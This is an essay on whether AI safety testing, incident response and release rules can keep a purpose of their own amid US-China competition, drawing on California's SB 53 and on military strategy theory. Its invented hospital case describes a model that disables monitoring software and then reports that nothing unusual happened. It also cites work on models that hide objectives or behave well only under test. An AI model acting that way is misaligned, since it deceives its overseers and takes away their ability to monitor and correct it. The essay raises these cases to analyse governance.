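# Can AI safety be a strategy of its own, or does it end up serving national competition?

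## Safety work, national aims and the question between them

AI safety work is the testing, incident handling and rule-making by which companies, governments and outside bodies try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced systems, also want to lead the world in AI. Much of the time these aims are compatible, since a system that wipes its customers' servers damages the reputation of the country it came from. But testing takes time, and a rule about what a company may release can slow the country that has the rule without slowing its rival. The question is whether safety work can then keep a purpose and strategy of its own, or whether it ends up serving the competition. The answer depends a good deal on what the work consists of and who the people doing it are accountable to.

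### Frontier models and their makers

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and planning an experiment, whereas a narrow system might only read X-rays. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as the most capable subset of general-purpose models. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without losing any of its abilities, because a better one has come out.

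Beyond that, definitions of frontier AI differ. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several. One, used in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, is based only on a model's capability relative to other models. Another adds the condition that the model could endanger public safety, and a more dismissive view is that the term is hype. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. It also includes robots and "agents" (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) if they run on a frontier model.

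Legislators need something they can measure, so they have used computing power as a stand-in. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the legislative archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same figure, and the European Union uses one ten times lower, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be far behind the most advanced models of the time. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this, since they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition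 every year from 2027.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on AI export controls, names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini among these models. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent". The Hindustan Times article *China's Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance* (July 2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have published many of their models openly, so that people can download and adapt them. It also reports that both sides generally accept that the United States has a small lead. The size of the lead matters because a country several years ahead could hold back a model for three months with little effect on its position.

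### Three kinds of safety work

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it fails and what effects it could have. Red teaming is a more aggressive form of testing in which people try to break or misuse the model. For example, the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

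Tests like these can show that a model has an ability, but they are bad at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks, while one that fails may only have been prompted badly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the same problem affects the most serious cases, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as bounds on demographic bias. But they object that recent laws rely on these tests for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, which would require looking inside the model, and outside testers rarely get that access.

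Incident response means noticing, reporting and containing an incident, then learning from it. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of a system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. According to AGORA, California's SB 53 counts it as a "critical safety incident" if a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone is hurt. The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Illinois allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable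 arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't).

A release standard is a rule about what a developer must show or put in place before it deploys a model or makes it public. SB 53 also includes one. By the time a large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

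This is a disclosure standard. A developer could publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day without breaking this rule, though the law also holds large developers to their own published safety frameworks. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. On November 18 the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

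SB 53, a state law written for safety, makes some room for national aims other than safety in two ways. Developers may redact information when necessary to protect US national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

### Who does the work, and who pays

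Most safety work happens inside the companies, which have the models and employ many of the people who understand them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as dividing the work accordingly, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence, and government bodies checking the claims. The obvious weakness is that a company's safety team is paid by the firm whose product it may want to delay. At the White House in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord intended to add other checks alongside such teams. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, each company is to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks whether problems get fixed. President Trump called the accord morally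 binding, but no one can enforce it in court.

Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department. These bodies are publicly funded, and their staff ultimately answer to ministers or a president. This frees them from any one company's sales targets but exposes them to pressure to serve the government's aims.

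Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI work for neither a developer nor a state, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. According to Seth and Sankarapu, companies grant this access voluntarily, and UK AISI is in the same position. Evaluators who cannot compel access have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate.

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI auditing. Moses describes two California laws: SB 813 creates a tier of state-credentialed auditors whom developers may choose to use, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. Mondaq reports that neither auditor nor developer there may have a financial interest in the other. This presumably doesn't rule out ordinary fees,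 since otherwise no one could do the audits, so developers will probably still pay their auditors, as companies do in financial auditing.

The field is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. There is nothing improper in these moves, but the people who check AI companies and the people who work at them have overlapping careers, even when their organisations are formally independent.

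### What the two states mean by leading

The US government's web page on its *AI Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (the companies, chips and users that grow up around a country's models) will set the world's standards and gain economic and security benefits. American official texts have begun to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", following an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29, but the aim is the same.

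China's counterpart is its 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature passed in March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents the plan as a bid for global leadership in AI and other technologies. In Euclera's unofficial English translation, the government undertakes to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and to spread AI through science, industry, public services and administration. The plan puts more weight on using AI than on having the best model. It seeks "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which sounds milder than dominance, but it also calls for strengthening China's capacity to innovate "for a dominant position of technological development", so the milder wording shouldn't be given much weight.

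"Leading" can therefore mean having the most capable models, getting the most economic use out of them, or drawing military strength from them. A safety delay does not affect these equally. A company that postpones a release loses customers and revenue, but it still has the model, and so does its government if the company cooperates.

### Safety and security

In everyday English, "safety" and "security" are nearly interchangeable, but engineers distinguish them. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao 2026; the author's English title is *Not All anquan Is the Same*) explains how. Safety engineers start from hazards such as faults, design errors, performance limits and foreseeable misuse, and ask whether the system will do intolerable harm to people or their surroundings. Security engineers start from an adversary who wants to break in, steal or corrupt, and ask whether the system can withstand the attack. Zhao cites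 a shorter definition from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm the system does to its environment and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. For example, a car has a safety problem if its cameras cannot cope with low sun, even when every part works as designed, and a security problem if a stranger can take it over remotely.

Safety and security often affect each other. An attack can make a train's brakes fail, and a maintenance password that engineers added for emergencies can let an intruder in. Zhao advises separating the two concepts before studying how they interact, because safety calls for a hazard analysis of how the system behaves when no one attacks it, while security calls for evidence about who might attack.

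AI misuse has features of both safety and security problems. Someone who gets a model's help in making a weapon is an adversary of sorts, but misuse belongs with safety work because the harm runs from the model to the public, as it does with accidents and loss of control. Stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a security matter. In national security, the thing to defend is the state, and the adversary is often another state. A model that escapes its operators' control would be just as dangerous if the United States had no rivals.

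Official language can blur the difference between safety and security. Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both, so translators into English have to choose. The official English text of Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 uses both words. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asks that AI remain "always under human control", a safety aim that doesn't depend on having an adversary. In the same passage, he urges countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". English speakers also swap the two words. Zhao's opening example is the British institute that replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025.

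### An invented case

Suppose a company is two weeks from releasing a new frontier model. In a test designed to provoke deception, its evaluators have had the model manage a simulated hospital network 200 times. In three runs, the model switched off monitoring software that was slowing it down, then reported that nothing unusual had happened. Nobody had attacked the system or told it to do this. The engineers believe retraining would fix the problem and take ten weeks. The nearest competitor, in a rival country, is eight weeks behind.

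An AI company's head of safety wants to delay releasing a model, but the technology minister wants it released now because hospitals around the world will choose a supplier this season and will not switch for years. Who decides when the model is released?

If the company were in California, its own management would probably decide whether to wait. The behaviour would not count as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety framework, which might not require it to wait. Federal officials might have seen the model early under the June 2026 order, but the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance.

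It is less clear what standard anyone should use to decide. The head of safety asks how likely the model is to hurt patients, which doesn't depend on the rival. The minister asks how much a ten-week delay would harm the country, and considers the flaw to the extent that a scandal would do more harm. Someone else might point out that if this company waits, hospitals will buy the rival's model, which may have the same flaw and may have had less testing. That person is also considering harm to patients, but has to take the rival into account, and the conclusion depends on a guess about a model that no one in the room has examined.

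More testing might not settle the disagreement. Suppose the engineers find a quick patch, and the patched model completes another 200 runs without a failure. The original failure rate was 3 in 200, or 1.5 percent, so if the patch did nothing and the runs are independent, the chance of 200 clean runs would be 0.985^200, or about 5 percent. The minister could reasonably call the problem fixed, and the head of safety could reasonably answer that one chance in twenty is high where hospitals are concerned, and that the patch may have trained the model to avoid failures only during tests. They agree on the numbers, so what happens to the model depends on which of them makes the final decision and whether the other is free to object in public.

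## What a strategy is, and what a strategic concept is

The head of safety and the technology minister both have a plan for the model, and each might call it a strategy. Military writers have argued for two centuries about a similar relationship between the general and the statesman, and about whether a profession with its own skills can also have its own purposes. Their theory is about war, so parts of it don't apply to a testing institute. But people who work on AI safety already borrow its vocabulary, so it helps to know what the words meant in military theory.

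### Grammar and logic

In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz described war as a continuation of the political dealings between states, with other means mixed in. He compared war to a language, writing that it "has certainly a grammar of its own, but its logic is not peculiar to ...". The grammar is the set of rules about what armies can do, such as how to concentrate troops and keep them fed. The logic is the reason for fighting, which comes from policy. Without policy, he thought, war is "a senseless thing without an object".

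The German word for policy, *Politik*, also means politics (Saunders 2020, *Logic and Grammar*), so the logic of a war includes both a government's decisions and the domestic struggles that produce them. Saunders also reports that the historian Hew Strachan reads strategy as part of the grammar. If Strachan is right, no strategy supplies its own final purpose, and a safety strategy "of its own" makes sense only if someone has first adopted safety as a policy.

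Clausewitz observed that politics matters a great deal in the plan of a war or a campaign, and often in the plan of a battle, but that nobody posts a sentry for political reasons. Safety work divides in much the same way. How many times to run a test, and whether three failures in 200 could be chance, are matters of grammar, but whether a model that fails that often may be sold to hospitals is a matter of policy.

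Clausewitz puts the soldier under the statesman because statesmen start the war and know what it is for, and because nobody can draw up a coherent plan while switching between a soldier's view and a politician's. This argument depends on his assumption that policy reconciles all the interests of the community, "even those of humanity". He knew that rulers could follow their vanity or private interests instead, but he set this aside because he thought the art of war could not guide policy in any case. If a government already gives the right weight to the people its AI systems might hurt, a separate safety purpose would only duplicate its policy. If it doesn't, Clausewitz offers little beyond the remark that people who complain about policy's influence on war should complain about the policy itself.

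Clausewitz did allow that statesmen may misunderstand military means and expect an effect contrary to their nature, like someone who speaks a foreign language badly and says what he didn't intend. A minister who thinks that passing a test proves a model harmless makes the same mistake. Clausewitz's remedy was to give the commander-in-chief a seat in the cabinet, and a government could do the same for a head of safety.

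Leaving the experts alone is also dangerous. The Prussian chief of staff Moltke held that policy must never interfere in the conduct of a war. Saunders cites the political scientist Snyder, who attributed Germany's wildly ambitious offensive of 1914 to the lack of civilian control over the army's plans. Without that control, Snyder argued, nothing checked the army's tendency to turn doctrines that served its own prestige and autonomy into dogma. A safety team with no outside check could likewise come to favour tests that make the team important. However, an article in Military Strategy Magazine leaves open the possibility that war has a logic of its own, and notes that a government that chooses to fight has to accept the constraints that fighting imposes.

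### Ends, ways and means

American officers have usually learned a simpler account. In 1989 Colonel Arthur Lykke, a professor at the US Army War College, wrote that strategy equals ends plus ways plus means, where ends are objectives, ways are courses of action and means are instruments. Webb (2019) writes in *Rethinking Strategy* that the model was Lykke's work alone, and that it met doubts about his expertise and about its assumptions, logic and evidence before it became dominant.

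The formula is easy to fill in for safety. The end might be that nobody uses the company's model to make a biological weapon. The ways are tests, filters on the model's answers and checks on suspicious accounts, and the means are 40 staff and a computing budget. One can then ask whether 40 people are enough.

ML Cavanaugh, an Army strategist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that strategy isn't arithmetic, because rifles do not convert into security at any fixed rate. He also objects that ends are seldom final, since American troops are still in Germany and Japan. The United States has had a poor strategic record since the formula spread, although he concedes that this is only a correlation. His most damaging objection is that the formula leaves out the enemy, who reacts. In the safety example, a would-be poisoner whose question the filter blocks will rephrase it, and the list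 of ends, ways and means is the same whether or not the filter catches the new version.

The War College's online journal, War Room, replied that the flaws were real but that Cavanaugh expected too much of a teaching model. Cavanaugh himself would keep the model for checking whether a plan is feasible. Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, makes the related complaint that the formula turns strategic thinking into planning around resources. He would rather define strategy as a theory of success, an explanation of why the chosen actions should work. That seems a better standard for safety too. "We have doubled the number of evaluators" describes means but doesn't explain why more evaluators should lead to fewer disasters.

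### Does strategy need an enemy?

In *The Future of Strategy*, Gray (2015) argued that a single general theory of strategy applies to all times, places and circumstances, from oared galleys to nuclear weapons. His version of the theory has 23 items. He defined tactics as doing things, and strategy as concerned with the consequences of what one does. Gray developed the theory to explain how to apply military force and threats, so it may not cover AI safety. He also agreed with Clausewitz that strategy is subordinate to politics.

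Against the "offensive realists" in international relations, he argued that great powers can't ignore the balance of power but don't have to seek domination. He also considered prudence the strategist's most important quality, because nobody can foresee the future. So even if safety work must answer to politics, a government could decide that preventing disasters matters more than a few months' lead over its rivals.

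Whether strategy needs an enemy depends on the definition. Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, separates an instrumental logic, in which people use means to reach an end, from an adversarial logic, in which they face an opponent with a will. The American admiral JC Wylie's definition, "a purpose together with a system of measures for its accomplishment", is purely instrumental and would cover a vaccination campaign. The French general André Beaufre's definition requires two opposing wills that use force to settle their dispute. Milevski thinks that understanding war requires both logics. He adds that classical Chinese strategic thought was less adversarial than Western thought, since it aimed to shape conditions beforehand so that the battle itself would never be decisive. Much AI safety work resembles this effort to shape conditions in advance.

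The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Milevski quotes at length, offers a middle position. Schelling took from game theory the idea of a game of strategy, in which each participant's best course depends on what he expects the others to do. He argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which the parties use promises as well as threats. Both sides can gain, as in market haggling, or lose, as in a strike or a price war. Enemies who both fear an accidental war can bargain over how to avoid one and remain enemies, which is the premise of arms control. Schelling's idea supports a definition of strategy wide enough to include AI safety: a choice of how to use available means to reach an end when others' choices affect the result.

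Milevski objects that game theory reduces strategy to making and communicating decisions and neglects carrying them out. The objection is a fair warning for incident response, where a company may correctly decide to shut a model down but have no one on the night shift who knows how.

Safety work faces several hazards, and they differ in how much they behave like opponents.

- **Accidents.** A model deletes a hospital's records because an engineer wrote a careless instruction. Nothing here has a will. Strachan, as Saunders reports, says that a struggle against an adversary without purpose is war only as a metaphor, and "the fight against accidents" is a metaphor in the same way.
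- **Misusers.** They come closest to a military opponent, since they look for gaps in the defences and change their approach when one of them closes.
- **Rivals' haste.** A competitor who skips tests isn't trying to cause a disaster. He wants to sell first, and a disaster might turn the public against the whole industry, himself included. This is Schelling's case of partly shared interests, which formal models of races try to capture.
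- **The AI systems themselves.** If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the evaluator faces something that responds to the evaluator's own methods. Whether the model intends anything is a further question. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to, and doctors still have to plan for it.

Only the accidents don't react to efforts to prevent them, but even they depend partly on people's decisions. For example, how long a company tests may depend on what it expects an outside evaluator to find and publish.

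### Strategy, constraint or technical function

There is a reasonable case against calling safety a strategy at all. A laboratory that tests the strength of steel has methods, but it doesn't have a strategy in any interesting sense, because other people decide whether to build the bridge. Some of an AI evaluator's work is similar, and an evaluator who started choosing tests for their political effect would be less useful to everyone. Another article in Military Strategy Magazine objects to ends, ways and means because, taken to an extreme, they turn strategy into an engineering problem, but there is nothing wrong with treating much of safety work that way.

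Alternatively, safety is a constraint on someone else's strategy. Let A(x) be the national advantage from a release plan x, and R(x) the risk of serious harm. A government could choose the plan with the greatest A(x) among those with R(x) ≤ r, where r is a fixed limit. Or it could give risk a weight λ and maximize A(x) − λR(x), in which case a large enough advantage would justify any risk, including one above r. Calling safety a constraint may therefore protect it better than calling it a goal, because officials weigh goals against each other.

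But somebody has to choose the limit r, and somebody has to measure the risk R(x). A minister who can raise the limit whenever it gets in the way is in effect trading risk against other goals again. A limit also gives a company no reason to reduce the risk further once the risk is below r, and it doesn't help a safety body decide how to spend its time.

The case for the word "strategy" depends on choices of this last kind. Suppose an institute tests 20 models a year, all with the developers' consent, and 4 of them have a dangerous flaw. If the institute reports privately, it finds all 4 flaws, and the companies fix a fraction f of them. If it publishes, half the companies stop cooperating, so it tests 10 models and finds 2 flaws, but the publicity gets both fixed. Publishing then leads to more repairs if f is below a half. If the companies with the most to hide leave first, and the institute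 finds only 1 flaw, publishing is better only if f is below a quarter.

The institute can't choose a policy from better tests alone. It also needs to forecast how companies will respond, and none of them is its enemy. So running a test is like the work of a steel laboratory, and a release threshold is a constraint, but a body that decides what to test, whom to warn and when to publish needs a strategy. Whether that strategy serves the body's own goal is a separate question, and the best text on it is about a navy.

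### A fleet with nothing to fight

The political scientist Huntington (1954) argued in *National Policy and the Transoceanic Navy* that to justify its existence, a military service first needs a strategic concept, a statement of how, when and where it expects to protect the nation against some threat. Without one, he thought, a service loses direction among conflicting goals and eventually decays. It may also do other useful things, such as disaster relief, because it already exists, but the nation created it to meet a threat.

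Public support comes next, because a service uses people and money that society could have used elsewhere. If politicians and voters can't tell what a service is for, they will be indifferent or hostile when it asks for funds. Organisation also depends on the strategic concept, since a structure that suits one task may be wrong for another. Huntington concluded that there is no ideal form of military organisation.

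His example was the US Navy in 1945. It had 15 battleships, 100 aircraft carriers, 70 cruisers, 350 destroyers and 200 submarines, the largest fleet in its history. For half a century the Navy had followed Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer who taught that a navy's job was to win command of the sea by destroying the enemy's fleet. That made sense when there were several naval powers, but by 1945 the Japanese and German navies were gone, and the Soviet Union was a land power. An Air Force officer asked whom this big Navy was planning to fight. In a 1949 Gallup poll, 76 percent of Americans expected the Air Force to play the most important part in winning a future war, and 4 percent said the Navy.

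The Navy had no accepted purpose, so it defended its organisational autonomy instead and resisted the unification of the armed forces. This allowed critics to portray the admirals as selfish. Any safety body that argues for its independence before explaining what the independence is for could face the same criticism.

Huntington believed that naval writers had since found a new concept. The Navy already had command of the sea, and would use it to project power onto land along the coasts of Europe and Asia, with carrier aircraft, landing forces and missiles. Defence against submarines would be vital but secondary, because it protected the Navy's base at sea and was not the reason for having a Navy.

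Wills (2026), in *Samuel Huntington and the U.S. Navy*, disputes Huntington's history. He writes that the Navy had a war plan against the Soviet Union in 1946 and briefed President Truman on it in early 1947, seven years before Huntington's article, but had no version for the public. If so, the Navy's problem was less that it lacked a purpose than that few outsiders knew about it. A safety institute whose work is mostly classified could easily have the same problem. Huntington later supported the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which strengthened joint command of the services, and Wills argues that this weakened the distinct naval voice Huntington had seemed to want in 1954.

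Near the beginning of the article, Huntington defines a service's purpose as its "role in implementing national policy". This is the article's most important point for safety work. The Navy's concept was distinct in that neither the Army nor the Air Force could have adopted it, but it wasn't independent of national policy, and Huntington never suggested that it should be. A safety body could likewise have a clear concept, public support and a sensible organisation, and still be carrying out a policy that puts national advantage first.

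His advice on survival also poses a problem for AI safety. He wrote that when a threat fades, a military service that wants to continue must find a concept related to some other threat. This was reasonable enough for a navy in the Cold War. But a testing institute that follows the same advice when ministers lose interest in accidents will look for a threat that does interest them, most obviously a foreign rival.

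### Two drafts

Here is an attempt at a strategic concept for a company's safety team, with a gap where the hard part comes:

> The safety team protects the public from serious harm caused by the company's models, whether through a fault, misuse or a model acting against its instructions. It tests each model before release and after every major change. It watches for incidents as long as anyone uses the model. It holds back a release when the risk exceeds the limit that ______ sets.

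Most of this is easy to write, and it is somewhat useful. It makes removing rude jokes and filling in customers' questionnaires side duties for the team. It also affects how the company should be organised. A team that can hold back a release shouldn't report to the executive whose bonus depends on that release, and it needs time in the schedule before launch.

The draft has to fill the gap by naming whose policy the team serves. If the chief executive sets the limit, the team carries out the policy of the person most exposed to competitors. If the board sets it, the team carries out the policy of the owners, who may be more patient. If a law sets it, the team applies public policy inside a private company. Writing "protects the public" isn't enough, because the chief executive, the board and lawmakers could all accept that phrase and still disagree about the hospital model.

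For this team, public support mostly means the support of the directors who fund it. The team can tell them, often truthfully, that safety prevents lawsuits and keeps large customers. But if it makes only this argument, it invites the directors to judge it by revenue, and then it has little case for addressing a risk to people who will never buy anything from the company.

A government institute's draft has two gaps:

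> The institute protects ______ against serious harm from domestic and foreign frontier models. It tests them before release when it can get access, and otherwise afterwards. It warns the people at risk and advises against a release when the danger exceeds the limit that ______ sets.

Suppose the first gap is filled with "the nation". On the same day, the institute finds the same flaw in a domestic model, where it will mostly hurt customers abroad, and in a foreign model that sells well at home. An official could honestly cite the concept's wording to argue for a quiet note to the domestic company and a public warning about the foreign model. If the gap is filled with "people, wherever they live", both findings call for the same warning. The wording of the purpose changes what the institute publishes, even though the tests, the staff and the flaw are the same.

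How long the first answer lasts depends on the second gap. A minister who sets the limit can change it when the rival catches up, while a legislature that writes the limit into law must vote to change it. In either case the institute implements national policy, as Huntington's form requires. This is true even if the institute protects people everywhere, since a parliament may choose that as its policy. The institute can gain independence from one national aim by serving another that somebody with authority has adopted. Without such a policy, an institute that defies the minister on safety grounds has only its own opinion to rely on.

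The institute also has a harder time than a navy explaining itself to voters, because when it succeeds, nothing happens. Officials who need money may find it easier to point to a named rival than to an accident that didn't occur.

### A theory of victory for AI

Huntington's form is for a single organisation. Some AI governance researchers want a statement of purpose for the whole field, which they call a "theory of victory", a term from the military debate. Cavanaugh quotes the historian Eliot Cohen, who describes strategy as "a theory of victory". Hoffman, writing for the US National Defense University, argues that the overlooked element of strategy is such a theory, which explicitly explains how actions cause success.

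In the AI version, a theory of victory consists of an endgame and a plausible route to it. The endgame is "existential security", a state in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future is negligible, either for good or for long enough that people can plan carefully. People have to be able to act on the route, so hoping for a technical barrier doesn't count, and it should work under a range of assumptions about how fast AI develops and how hard it is to control. The proposal's supporters think a positive goal is easier to plan for than a list of catastrophes to avoid. They also worry that people in the field are pursuing incompatible goals without noticing.

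An obvious objection is that safety, like fire prevention, is a continuing task with no final victory. Cavanaugh says much the same about war when he complains that ends don't end. The supporters reply that any risk of extinction that persists will eventually cause extinction. They are right if the risk is constant. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. But if the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every decade, the total over all future time is only about 2 percent. Improvement could therefore be enough if it is steady, and nobody would have to identify the moment of victory.

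The proposal describes three possible theories without choosing among them. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the agreement indefinitely. Under an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, prevents anyone else from building dangerous systems. "Defensive acceleration" means developing protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity, faster than the technologies that help attackers.

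All three depend on what states do, even though their aim, the survival of humanity, sounds like a purpose above national policy. A moratorium needs rival states to cooperate, and to trust or verify each other's compliance. Several states could set up a Leviathan together, but it could also come from whoever builds the most powerful system first, in which case safety would depend on someone winning the race. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested something similar shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wanted the United States to use its temporary nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it, by war if necessary. A safety institute that believed in a moratorium would want its government to negotiate with the rival, while one that believed in a Leviathan built by its own country would want that country to have the longest possible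 lead.

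## Coincidence, subordination and absorption

An institute that wants its own country to build the first well-controlled AI, because it thinks this is safest for everyone, will give much the same advice as an institute that simply wants its country to win. Outsiders reading their reports may not be able to tell them apart, and after a few years some of the staff may not be able to either. Detecting the difference requires finding cases where safety and winning call for different actions.

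A state's other aims, such as its own survival and its citizens' health, can conflict with its aim of leading its rivals in AI.

### Four relations

Take the hospital model again, which switched off monitoring software in 3 of 200 test runs. The head of safety wants a ten-week delay.

Under **coincidence**, the minister wants the delay too, because a scandal would lose the country its export orders. Safety and competition are both reasons to delay, so the delay doesn't show which one led to the decision.

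Under **subordination**, the competitive aim prevails when it conflicts with safety. For example, a minister wants a model released now, the head of safety advises against it in writing, and the model is released anyway. The head of safety keeps the same staff and methods, and can give the same advice about the next model.

Under **absorption**, nobody writes the contrary judgement. The company has begun to judge its safety team by how many foreign hospitals accept the team's certificates, and the evaluators report the three failures as a risk to sales. The evaluators may be as skilled as before and run more tests, but the team no longer has a purpose that would let it judge a release that sold well to be a mistake.

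Under **separation**, a safety body can reach, publish or enforce a judgement that goes against the competitive aim, and the judgement stands. These are different powers, so anyone asking whether an institute is independent has to say which one they mean. An institute that can publish but can't block a release may publish an unedited warning on the day the minister releases the model. Its judgement is then separate, but the release decision still subordinates safety. This would not be full accountability as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines it, because that requires an independent body that can get information, demand a justification and impose consequences.

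### Counting only the conflicts

The test that follows from these definitions is to look only at decisions where safety and competition would lead to different choices, and see which prevails.

A ministry can usually follow its safety institute's advice without giving safety any weight. Suppose it makes 100 release decisions in five years and follows the advice in 96 of them. If the competitive aim recommended the same decision in all 96 cases, and the ministry released the model against the institute's advice in the other 4, then a ministry that cared only about competition would have produced the same record.

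The 96 agreements are worthless as evidence of which aim governs a ministry. Suppose officials follow their governing aim 90 percent of the time. If a delay serves both safety and competition, a safety-led ministry and a competition-led one each delay with probability 0.9. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the delay is not evidence for either explanation. If a delay serves safety but a release serves competition, the safety-led ministry releases with probability 0.1 and the competition-led one with probability 0.9, so each release favours the competition explanation by 9 to 1. Four releases out of four, if they are independent, favour it by 9^4, or 6,561 to 1. I made up the 90 percent figure, but the ratio of 1 doesn't depend on it.

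The test is hard to apply because evaluators who expect to lose may stop writing contrary advice, leaving no conflicts on record. A record without conflicts could therefore mean that the aims agree or that competition has absorbed safety. One way to find out is to compare matched cases. If an institute finds the same flaw in a domestic and a foreign model and warns the public only about the foreign one, competition has affected its judgement even if nobody overruled it. The stakes also matter, since a safety body may win a dispute over a week's delay but lose one over a year's.

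People can also reinterpret the aims after the event so that they seem to agree. They can say that a delay helped competition because trust attracts customers, or that a hasty release helped safety because the rival's model would have been less safe. The second claim may be true, in which case the aims did not conflict. Establishing which choice would have served each aim therefore requires documents written before the outcome was known, as well as evidence about the rival's model, which is often missing.

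### Arms control

Arms control is a hard example because its best-known theorists deliberately put it inside military strategy. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, described a new approach that treated deterrence as the keystone of American security policy and tried to improve it. He and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The Stimson Center lists the book's three objectives as avoiding a war neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence of any war that happens. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, calls arms control an extension of traditional strategy towards collaboration with potential enemies, and warns that it might not reduce the number of weapons. Missiles on submarines are hard to destroy in a first strike, so a country that wants a stable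 peace might buy more of them.

Arms control can be part of national strategy without being subordinate to competition. A state that wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war is pursuing its own survival, and it may accept a smaller lead over its rivals to achieve that. The Carnegie Council's *Arms Control and the New Strategic Concept* insists that arms control can only be a "way" of policy and never an "end", but a way can serve survival as easily as superiority. AI safety work can likewise be part of national strategy without always giving way to competition.

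A treaty is weak evidence of which aim a government put first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces three purposes to three beliefs about why wars happen. People who blame arms manufacturers and militarist interest groups want disarmament, people who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and people who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that hurt the adversary more than themselves. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, served all three purposes over its lifetime. Its supporters didn't have to agree about the cause of war, and the fact that the United States signed it is not enough to establish why.

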